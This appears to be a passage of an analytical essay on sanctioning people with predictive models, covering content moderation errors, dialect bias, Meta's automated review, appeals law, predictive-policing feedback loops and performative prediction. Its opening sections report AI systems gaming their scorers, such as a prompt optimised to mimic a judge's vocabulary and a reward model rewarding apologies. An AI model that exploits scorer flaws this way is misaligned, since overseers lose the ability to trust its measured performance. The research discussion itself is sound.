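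Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that a system's score can rise without the system getting better at its task, whether developers train a model's parameters, pick the best of many outputs or rewrite a prompt. When developers pick from more outputs, they are more likely to select one that exploits a rare flaw in the scorer. If one output in 1,000 exploits such a flaw, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 outputs will. Wahi also describes a case in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a system's pass rate on one measure from 23.1% to 80.0% by making it copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's actual task was finding defects, and its precision at that hadn't improved.

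Some scoring errors are harmless. If a scorer rates every output 5 points too high, the best output still comes first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by their effect on training. The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, which can lead the model to produce the bad output. Giving a bad output a middling score can also do harm, because training can stall there. A developer who knows only a scorer's overall accuracy can't tell which kinds of errors it makes.

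The best evidence comes from reward models, which predict people's preferences among a language model's outputs. Developers train language models to produce outputs that reward models score highly, so a reward model has much the same role as a moral prediction model in a system that rewards approved behavior. According to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), one such training run went wrong because the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses with apologies.

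Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether more accurate judges train better models. They trained language models to write stories that a judge, also a language model, would prefer. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the story-writing model reached a higher peak rating from a separate, larger reference judge when it trained with the verdict-only judge.

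In one run with a reasoning judge, the story-writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. Another writer, trained with the same judge before the judge had any special training, ended at 542. The judge was about 60% accurate on the fixed test without that training and about 83% accurate with it.

These results are limited because the reference judge was a language model trained on votes on Reddit stories, and it gave verdicts without reasoning, like the judges that did better. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it picked the one from the verdict-only method in 42, a difference too small to show which method was better. In one highly rated set of stories, 94% began with the same line, so high ratings from the reference judge don't guarantee good writing. Still, the study shows that accuracy on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how a scorer will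 perform once another system is learning from it.

Developers also can't rely on a fall in overall performance to warn them of a problem. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots that learn from an automatic visual scorer, describes cases in which the robots completed more tasks while one kind of failure became more common. A developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

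Jiminy Cricket showed no such decline, since the filtered agent behaved better than the unfiltered one at every stage of training. But these agents were weak players and had little chance to find mistakes they could exploit. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues gave the filtered agent a proposal model trained on more data and kept the same filter, the agent's progress rose from 3.39% to 3.62% and its harmfulness rose from 1.48 to 2.16. They attribute this to the new training data, which may have biased the agent towards harmful commands. The result still shows that a filter tested with one agent may work much less well with another.

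Developers can respond by retraining the scorer on people's judgments of the new outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows the decline but helps less with each round. Keeping a separate set of human judgments that the system never trains on is also sensible, because it lets people notice when the scores stop matching the real quality.

### Asking a person

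A filter doesn't have to choose between blocking and allowing. It can also pause and ask someone. Suppose asking costs *c* and the person always answers correctly. Asking is then the cheapest option when

*c* / *b* < *s* < 1 − *c* / *a*,

assuming again that a correct block costs nothing. With *a* at 9, *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, an operator considering a ban should ask whenever the probability of a violation is between 0.5 and about 0.94. For a veto on a machine, with *a* at 1 and *b* at 9, the range is from about 0.06 to 0.5. Asking prevents some of the mistakes that a learning agent would otherwise exploit, but only if the classifier is unsure about them. In the example with 100 options, it wouldn't help if the two missed shortcuts had scores of 0.01.

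Another approach is for the machine to ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar, whatever the score. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has to learn in a world where some mistakes are irreparable. Trial and error won't work there, because an untried action might be excellent or disastrous and the agent can't safely find out which. The agent follows its own judgment in situations similar to those it has already seen. In others, it asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

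Plaut and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's over time while the agent asks for help less and less often. The main assumptions are that the agent can measure how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one remains roughly correct in similar ones. Moral questions often violate the second assumption. Taking a lamp from a shop with the owner's permission is almost identical to taking it without permission, but the moral judgment is different.

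The guarantee can also take a very long time to become useful. If describing a situation requires *n* numbers, the bound on the agent's total shortfall over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall would take about four million times as many steps. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent may learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

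*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its estimate of how well things will go falls too low, and takes control back once the estimate recovers. It also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn new behavior without trying anything that all the mentors would avoid. Both methods use the mentors' conduct as the standard. They can stop an agent from doing worse than its supervisors, but the agent can learn any prejudice those supervisors share.

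### Whether a restrained agent acts morally

An agent that avoids stealing because a filter lowers the value of theft may still not be acting morally. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when the behavior of an agent trained by trial and error, or reinforcement learning (RL), counts as moral. They argue that the agent's design must include a moral reward function, which rates actions by a moral standard and is separate from the rewards for its other goals. A course of action is then moral to the extent that it scores well on that function, just as it is rational to the extent that it achieves the agent's own goals.

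Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to an earlier project that taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned part of its behavior from demonstrations, through a single set of rewards that mixed the value of eating dots with a penalty for eating ghosts. They conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the result moral, because morality can no longer be distinguished from success in the game. Jiminy Cricket's filter does better on this test. Its moral score and its estimate of future points come from separate models, so a developer can see when an action was expected to earn points but was flagged as immoral.

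The filter does less well on another of Knoks and Slavkovik's distinctions, between a reason against an act and an overall verdict that the act is wrong. In their example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning on the way. The promise is a reason to go to dinner, but saving the child is right overall. Hendrycks and colleagues labelled an action immoral if it had a bad aspect, even if something else could outweigh it. A filter that uses those labels treats every such aspect as decisive. It would subtract 10 from the value of breaking down a door to rescue someone, however much good the rescue would do.

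Knoks and Slavkovik similarly criticize a system that ranks its values in a fixed order, because the importance of each moral consideration changes from case to case. A developer could reduce the problem with a classifier that takes the whole situation as input and gives an overall verdict, but a single score would still not identify the considerations for and against an action. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the decisions of an agent trained on human feedback have no real justification beyond "it maximized the reward". Nobody needs a better explanation when the agent leaves a lamp in a shop, but a tenant needs one when the software refuses to book a repair.

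## Automated content moderation and the people it misjudges

Large social media platforms have used software to judge people's posts for years, and their record is the best evidence of what happens when such judgments trigger sanctions. The software can remove a post, limit how many people see it or suspend the user's account, often before a person has reviewed the post. Only some of these systems predict moral judgments, so their failures aren't always failures of moral prediction.

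### Three designs

Perspective was trained on annotators' ratings of how toxic comments were. The definition of toxicity includes "rude" and "disrespectful", which are terms of disapproval, so a toxicity score predicts a moral judgment, though a narrow one. The annotators weren't applying any website's rules, so a site that removes every comment scoring above 0.9 relies on the Violation premise as well as on Accuracy.

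*Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for Reddit's volunteer moderators that was trained on moderators' past decisions rather than on people's opinions. The researchers collected comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities and trained a separate classifier for each community to predict whether its moderators would remove a new comment. A comment's score is the number of classifiers that predict removal, and moderators using the tool choose what happens at each score level.

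Four moderators tested Crossmod by reviewing comments it had scored. They came from two communities, each with over 10 million subscribers. Crossmod predicted their decisions with 86% accuracy, and they said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. Yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. The panel was small, but the result should concern anyone who trains a model on past removals. A comment may have stayed up only because no moderator read it, so the fact that it wasn't removed is weak evidence that it was acceptable.

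Moderators apply rules, and they also remove comments for being off-topic or for advertising, so Crossmod's predictions are closer to findings that a comment broke a rule than to strictly moral judgments. But most of the 100 classifiers reflect the rules of communities other than the one being moderated, and a joke that breaks the rules of a science forum may be welcome on a comedy forum.

In the third design, an operator gives a language model a written policy and asks whether a post breaks it. The model can present its answer as a violation finding, naming the rule and quoting the offending words. This doesn't require predicting anyone's judgment in principle, but the model may do so in practice. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta trains its moderation models on human reviewers' past decisions. A model trained this way learns how reviewers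 applied the policy, including any mistakes they made regularly.

Perspective is therefore the only one of the three that straightforwardly predicts moral judgments. The other two are still relevant because any system that penalises people automatically has to deal with rare violations, uneven errors and appeals.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Most flags on the tenants' forum were false positives when one comment in 100 was offensive. A much more accurate system can do just as badly if violations are rarer. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 break a rule, and its system correctly classifies 99% of the violations and 99% of the acceptable posts. It flags 990 violations, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable posts, so only about 9% of its 10,980 flags are correct.

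The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *t* the share of violations that the system flags and *f* the share of acceptable posts that it flags, then

precision = *p* × *t* / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When violations are rare, precision depends mostly on *f*. To reach 90% precision in this example while catching 99% of violations, the system could flag only about one in 9,000 acceptable posts.

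A platform can improve precision without a better model by checking only the posts that users report. Suppose users report 5,000 of the million posts, including all 1,000 violations. The system still catches 990 violations but flags only 40 acceptable posts, so 96% of its flags are correct. The real gain would be smaller, because users don't report every violation and the acceptable posts they do report are probably harder to classify than average.

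Having someone read the flagged posts also helps. If a moderator judges 95% of the 10,980 flagged posts correctly, and her errors are unrelated to the system's, she will confirm about 940 violations and wrongly mark about 500 acceptable posts as violations. Precision rises from 9% to about 65%, but she has to read nearly 11,000 posts.

Meta's real figures are much better than 9%. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. These figures are compatible because the first two are shares of removals, while the last is a share of everything people posted. Even that small share can mean many mistakes, because people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly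 200 million wrongful removals.

Precision also doesn't measure the violations a system misses. A platform can achieve high precision by removing only the most blatant posts. Social Media Today argues that Meta makes fewer mistakes when it removes less, and notes that Meta's proactive action against bullying and harassment fell by 20%. Removing less does reduce the number of mistakes, but it raises precision only if the company mainly stops removing doubtful posts. Leaving those posts up may make sense for sarcasm but not for threats.

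Software can also make the same mistake across an entire platform at once, while a tired moderator's mistakes affect only the cases she reviews. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

### Whose posts get flagged

False positives do more damage when they repeatedly affect the same people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled tweets. They used a statistical model to estimate which tweets were in African American English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. Annotators had labelled these tweets offensive or abusive more often than other tweets.

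Classifiers trained on the two collections learned the same pattern. One of them flagged 46% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in English more typical of white Americans. Perspective had a similar weakness. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score below 0.1 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, a score above 0.9.

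The researchers then asked new annotators whether tweets in African American English were offensive. Annotators who learned the likely dialect of a tweet, or the likely race of its author, were significantly less likely to call it offensive. So some of the original disapproval probably came from misunderstanding. A classifier that perfectly predicted the uninformed annotators' judgments would satisfy the Accuracy premise but misread the tweets as they did. The 46% may understate the problem, because a harmless tweet that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive counted as a correct flag.

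Many platforms give users "strikes" for violations and ban them after a certain number, which magnifies small differences in error rates. Suppose a platform bans anyone who gets five strikes in a year, and two people each post 1,000 acceptable comments that year. The system wrongly penalises 0.2% of the first person's comments and 0.4% of the second's, perhaps because of how she writes. On average, the first person will get two undeserved strikes and the second will get four. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the first person has about a 5% chance of a ban and the second about a 37% chance, which is seven times as high even though her error rate is only twice as high.

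The classifiers from 2019 are obsolete, and current language models are probably much better at recognising dialect, but it is less clear whether they are equally good in every language. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cites leaked Meta documents according to which the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77% of the Arabic posts the system deleted were nonviolent (a precision of 23%), not that it deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. EFF also reports that data for languages such as Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic contains errors because companies hired few annotators who speak them.

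### When models and people disagree

Two moderation systems with the same overall accuracy can penalise different people. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) shows that even the choice of random numbers used to start training can change which comments a model classifies as toxic, without changing its average performance. Some people therefore have their comments removed essentially by chance.

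In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave every system the same set of more than 1.3 million sentences, which combined hostile and other phrases with the names of 125 groups. The systems often disagreed about whether a sentence was hate speech, so two people who wrote the same sentence on websites using different systems could have been treated differently under identical rules. The systems were more consistent about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, class or interests. Artificial sentences don't show how often the systems would disagree about ordinary posts, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

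A website that switches moderation models can change what it punishes without changing its written policy. When Perspective closes, sites that replace it with a competitor will remove somewhat different comments, even if they keep the same threshold. According to The Decoder, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to Meta's own model, Muse Spark. Before switching, an operator can run both models on the same old posts and have people examine the cases where the results differ.

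Some disagreement between models reflects real disagreement between people. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated a toxicity classifier against individual annotators' stable opinions instead of the majority's label. The usual performance measure, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one, fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Much of the fall came from comments that people disagreed about.

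Some of the same researchers proposed a way for an operator to choose openly whose opinions should count. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, based on the comment's text, the annotator's other ratings, and the annotator's characteristics, such as gender and race. They used data from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments. The operator specifies a jury of 12, for example by reserving half the seats for women. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

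When practitioners designed their own juries, the verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier for 14% of comments. The outcome for those comments therefore depends on whose judgments the model predicts, a choice most developers make by default. The system also shows how the predicted jurors disagree, so an operator could choose to remove a comment only if ten of the 12 object, and to send a seven-to-five split to a moderator.

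The comparison with a jury is partly misleading, because real jurors hear both sides, argue and sometimes change their minds, while the people whose ratings the model predicts never see the comment. Demographic characteristics are also a crude guide to an individual's opinions. The operator decides who sits on the jury, so a landlord could choose jurors who rarely complain about landlords, although the choice would be written down and tenants could object to it.

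### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is running the largest current experiment with automated moderation. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, according to a Financial Times report described in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

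This result is strong because Meta reports improvement on both kinds of mistake, whereas raising or lowering a threshold usually reduces one kind and increases the other. If that is correct, keeping human reviewers would leave more abuse online and remove more acceptable posts. Some early results were much better than the average. In its plan for the new systems, Meta (2026) reports that one of them found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

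Human moderation also harms the people who do it. EFF, which has criticised automated moderation for years, accepts that its main benefit is to spare people from reviewing horrific material, work that often pays little and badly damages their mental health. EFF adds that the people who train the models face similar material. Still, a particular beheading video has to be labelled only once to train a model, whereas a moderation team may have to watch new copies of it every week.

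Meta's 13% is an average, so it could hide worse results for some users. Suppose human reviewers are equally accurate in all languages, and 90% of decisions concern posts in major languages. If the models make 20% fewer errors than the reviewers on those posts and 50% more on the rest, they make 13% fewer errors overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. These employees see individual failures rather than error rates, and some are watching colleagues lose their jobs, so their accounts can't refute the 13%. Error rates for each language would help show whether the models do worse in some languages.

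Total errors can also rise even when the error rate falls, because software makes it cheap to review more posts. If errors per decision fall by 13%, the total still rises once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes the same effect in the company's own enforcement, where acting on more content at a constant precision produces more false positives.

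Moreover, the comparison is with human reviewers applying Meta's rules, so it supports only the claim that the models can find violations.

### Losing an account

On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition during its nationwide protests against President Trump. The account was unavailable for about 90 minutes, and its organisers couldn't use it for several hours. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles and posts at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system misclassified this as bot activity.

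The case illustrates problems with automated enforcement in general, but it is no evidence against moral prediction, because no model had judged anything the coalition said. The system couldn't account for how much a suspension would matter that afternoon, and an apology the next day couldn't restore the audience the organisers had lost. Meta also gave the wrong reason at first, blaming unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting, so an appeal that day would have addressed the wrong behaviour. In the system's favour, another automated review found the mistake about an hour after the suspension.

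Ordinary users may wait much longer. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband and had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta restored them only after the newspaper intervened. A spokesman said that older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts in the report. That is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed.

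Brazil's presidential candidates were treated differently in the same year. Wallace reports that after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions on its accounts, Meta told the country's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta can evidently provide fast human review when a court is watching, but offering it to everyone would cost far more.

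In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined a permanent account ban for the first time. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it upheld the ban. The account had over 70,000 followers and had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board had no doubt that this was a credible threat, but it criticized how Meta had reached its decision.

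Meta had failed to review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The account's owner had broken other rules many times, and Meta had restricted his account ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live. His threats were ordinary posts, so this penalty did nothing to prevent them. Instagram had no temporary suspension for such violations, which left a large gap between losing live video and losing the account. Meta also published contradictory rules. It wrote on one page that a 30-day restriction on posting could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten.

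The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from people who said that Meta had banned them by mistake or without an explanation they could understand. Many described appeals that seemed to involve no human. The comments illustrate the harm a wrongful ban can do, including lost customers, contacts and friendships, but they can't show how common such bans are, because people with a grievance are much more likely to write in. McConnell, a member of the Board, adds in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that people can lose their entire photo library. He says that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons.

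The Oversight Board set out principles for all platforms rather than formal recommendations to Meta. It said a banned user should be told which rule she broke and what part automation played, keep access to this information after losing the account, and be able to appeal in writing. It asked platforms to give priority to human review in "edge cases", not to have a person decide every appeal. This may be realistic given the numbers, but someone has to identify the edge cases first, and a system that assigns high confidence to a wrong decision won't flag the post as one.

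### Reasons and appeals

EFF's position has changed as automation has spread. *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (York and McSherry, 2020) set out its view in April 2020, when platforms turned to software because the pandemic had suddenly reduced their moderation workforce. By July 2026, EFF had dropped its demand that automated moderation be temporary. It wrote that companies will use AI to moderate content in any case, and that the question is under what conditions they should.

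EFF accepts that automated moderation is permanent, but its conditions are demanding. It wants automated systems to help human moderators rather than replace them, and wants people to decide every appeal promptly. It also asks companies to audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and asks lawmakers not to pass laws that effectively require automated moderation. Meta, the largest platform, plans to automate 90% of some reviews, which is incompatible with the first condition because a model would decide those cases alone.

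Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a company that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its terms must normally give the user a statement of reasons. In it, the company must describe the facts behind the decision, say whether it used automated means, identify the term in question, explain why the content breaches it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

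A toxicity score alone does not meet this duty, because "Your comment scored 0.93" doesn't identify a term or explain how the comment breached it. The operator would also need a finding that the comment violated a term. A language model that applies a written policy can easily draft such an explanation, but a plausible explanation doesn't always give the true cause of the model's verdict.

The Act also requires online platforms, except small companies, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are handled, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means, so software alone could not properly decide an appeal like Hanson's. Users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. Appeals also help make enforcement legitimate, but their most immediate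 use is to correct mistakes.

Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. Suppose the platform with a million posts acts on all 10,980 flags, and 2% of the 9,990 people it wrongly penalises appeal. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would restore about 190 of their posts, leaving about 9,800 mistakes uncorrected. The platform would help far more people by raising its threshold, or by having someone read the flagged posts before it acts.

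## Predictive policing and how enforcement changes what is predicted

When a platform leaves 9,800 wrongful removals uncorrected, its log contains 9,800 violations that never happened. A model later trained on the log will learn from those mistakes as if they were real violations and may repeat them. The Stability premise, that acting on the predictions does not spoil them, would then be false. Researchers have studied this problem closely in predictive policing, where police use forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to watch.

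Predictive policing software forecasts crimes, offenders or victims rather than moral judgments, so its results are poor evidence of how well a model can predict what people think. But its training data come about in much the same way as content moderation data. Police records list the crimes that officers noticed or residents reported, and a moderation log lists the comments that someone read and removed. A developer who trains a model on either one treats a record of past enforcement as a record of wrongdoing. Crossmod's developers did something similar when they trained it on Reddit moderators' removals.

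### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac examined the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were far more concentrated. Two mostly poor and non-white areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

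Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company founded in Santa Cruz. The algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its location, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time:

predicted rate = *μ* + Σ *θω*e^(−*ωt*),

where *μ* is the location's background rate, the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, and *t* is the time since each one. The number *θ* sets how much a crime raises the forecast and *ω* how quickly the effect fades. If Oakland's police had followed these forecasts every day in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

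To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police who patrol a place find more crime there. They added 20% to the crimes observed in each targeted location and had the algorithm use the enlarged records for later forecasts. Its forecasts for targeted locations exceeded those for the rest of the city by more and more.

The study has important limits. The Markup (2021) points out that it didn't use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), PredPol's software was built to forecast property crime, whereas Lum and Isaac studied drugs. The survey-based estimates of drug use could also be wrong. HRDAG, the human rights research group behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on those estimates, because extra discoveries in targeted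 places would make even initially representative records unrepresentative. That is correct, but the size of the effect depends on how much more crime police find when they look harder, which the study assumed was 20%.

### Patrols and records in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a simple model with one officer and two areas, A and B:

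1. Put a ball in an urn for every crime on record, red for area A and black for area B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer patrols the area that matches its color.
3. If she finds a crime, add another ball of that color. If she finds none, leave the urn as it is.

The area she doesn't visit can't gain a ball that day, however much crime happens there.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, but A starts with 20 records and B with 10, perhaps because an earlier police chief preferred to patrol A. The officer goes to A two thirds of the time, so the next ball added will be red with a probability of 2/3. After that, the expected share of red balls is

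(2/3 × 21/31) + (1/3 × 20/31) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. The same holds at every later step. Individual runs of the model do vary, and each settles on a share that is partly a matter of luck. These shares average two thirds, and in about 97% of runs A ends up with more than half of the patrols permanently. Collecting more data doesn't correct the error, because the new records reflect where the officer went.

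The outcome is more extreme when crime rates differ. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that B instead ends up with all of them. When the areas have equal numbers of crime records, the next record has a 52% chance of coming from B, and each record from B makes a visit to B more likely the next day.

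This result applies to the very long run. By a rough calculation, if each area started with 100 records, A would still get about 30% of the patrols after 1.4 million recorded crimes. The drift is faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. In a simulation with Oakland data, the model eventually sent all officers to the busiest area, whereas patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% there and the rest to the second busiest.

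Reports from residents reduce the problem, since people can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the busiest Oakland area about 60% of patrols, slightly above the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crimes at the rate they occur, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. When they simulated PredPol's algorithm, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

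Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. Before adding a ball for a crime the officer found, draw a second ball, and add the new one only if the second ball is the other color. If A gets 90% of the patrols, this discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. The daily chances of a new record are then

A: 0.9 × (crime rate in A) × 0.1
B: 0.1 × (crime rate in B) × 0.9.

The patrol shares cancel out, so new records are added in proportion to the crime rates. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a version of this correction kept the forecasts close to the right ratio, though they were still noisy.

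A moderation company could do something similar by giving less weight to violations in places it checks often. It would need to know how likely moderators were to check each comment, which is easiest if they also read a random sample of comments that nobody flagged. But this correction can't remove bias in how moderators judge the comments they read. They might, for example, be stricter with younger tenants.

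The urn model also leaves out deterrence, because its crime rates stay the same wherever the officer goes. If patrols prevent crime in A, she will find less there, and patrols based on her records will start to shift back to B. Whether the feedback grows or corrects itself therefore depends on whether patrols mainly uncover crime or prevent it.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

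Enforcement can also change what people do or believe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Punishment may work this way too. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), an undergraduate thesis based on Philadelphia court records, presents evidence that imprisonment itself makes later convictions more likely, even after accounting for known risk factors. A score that predicts reconviction and helps send someone to prison could therefore make reconviction more likely.

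Perdomo and colleagues write *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when people act on a model with settings *θ*. This allows two standards for a good model:

- A **stable** model has the lowest average error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest average error when each possible model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

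*From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as good prediction in hindsight and optimality as counterfactual, since it depends on what would have happened if people had used a different model.

The paper's example of a biased coin can be adapted to the tenants' forum. Suppose 70% of members would find a certain kind of sarcasm offensive if there were no scores. The forum then displays a score beside each comment, and each percentage point above 50% raises the share of members who object by a fifth of a point.

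| Model | Score it displays | Members who then object | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before scores appeared | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the company keeps retraining, the score rises from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at 75%. It then matches the disapproval members report, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, but the scores themselves caused five points of that disapproval. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable predictor induces can't show that the predictor is suboptimal. The company could detect the shift only by comparing the new ratings with older ones, or with ratings from members who never saw the scores.

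The optimal model overstates disapproval by about six points, yet it has the lowest average error because it pushes members closer to agreement, and people who agree are easier to predict. A company that rewarded its engineers only for accuracy after deployment could end up rewarding them for making opinion more uniform.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones. This gives an operator some reassurance if members hardly notice the scores. But the results concern predictive error, and a model can be stable even when it partly shapes the opinions it measures.

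### How enforcement could change moral opinion

Enforcement can also affect a moral prediction model trained on ratings rather than removals. An operator can collect new ratings at any time, but enforcement can change who gives them. Suppose 60 of 100 members find blunt comments offensive and 40 don't. If suspensions drive away half of the 40, then 60 of the remaining 80 members, or 75%, will object in the next survey, even though nobody has changed their mind. An operator who sees only the second survey might take it as evidence that the community's support for its policy has grown.

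Members who stay may also become less willing to disagree. Someone who has seen a neighbor suspended for a joke might mark a similar joke as offensive because she thinks the company wants that answer. Others might infer from the suspension that most members dislike such jokes, and change their own behavior.

The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied this kind of inference around the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in favor of same-sex marriage. In a 2017 paper, they reported that the ruling changed how much support people thought same-sex marriage had, but found no corresponding change in people's own attitudes. An experiment before the ruling, in which some participants read that a favorable decision was likely, had similar results.

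If suspensions have the same effect, the wording of a survey matters. Enforcement could quickly change the answers to "Would most members find this offensive?", which measure the perceived norm. Answers to "Do you find this offensive?" might change less, provided that members trust the survey to be anonymous. The study is only suggestive here, because a famous court's ruling on marriage is very different from a landlord's software muting a tenant.

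The company could test the effect on its own forum by asking a random sample of members to rate the same old comments before enforcement starts and again six months later. It could try to include people who have left by then. If it introduced automatic suspensions only in randomly chosen sections, it could also compare the members who mostly use those sections with the rest. This would help separate the effect of enforcement from a general change in manners.

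Changing opinion isn't always a failure. A rule against racial slurs may be partly intended to make members find slurs less acceptable, and they may later be glad that it did. But the operator then can't treat the new disapproval of slurs as independent evidence that the rule was right. The operator needs a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on how many members agree with it after months of enforcement.

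### Trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Chicago

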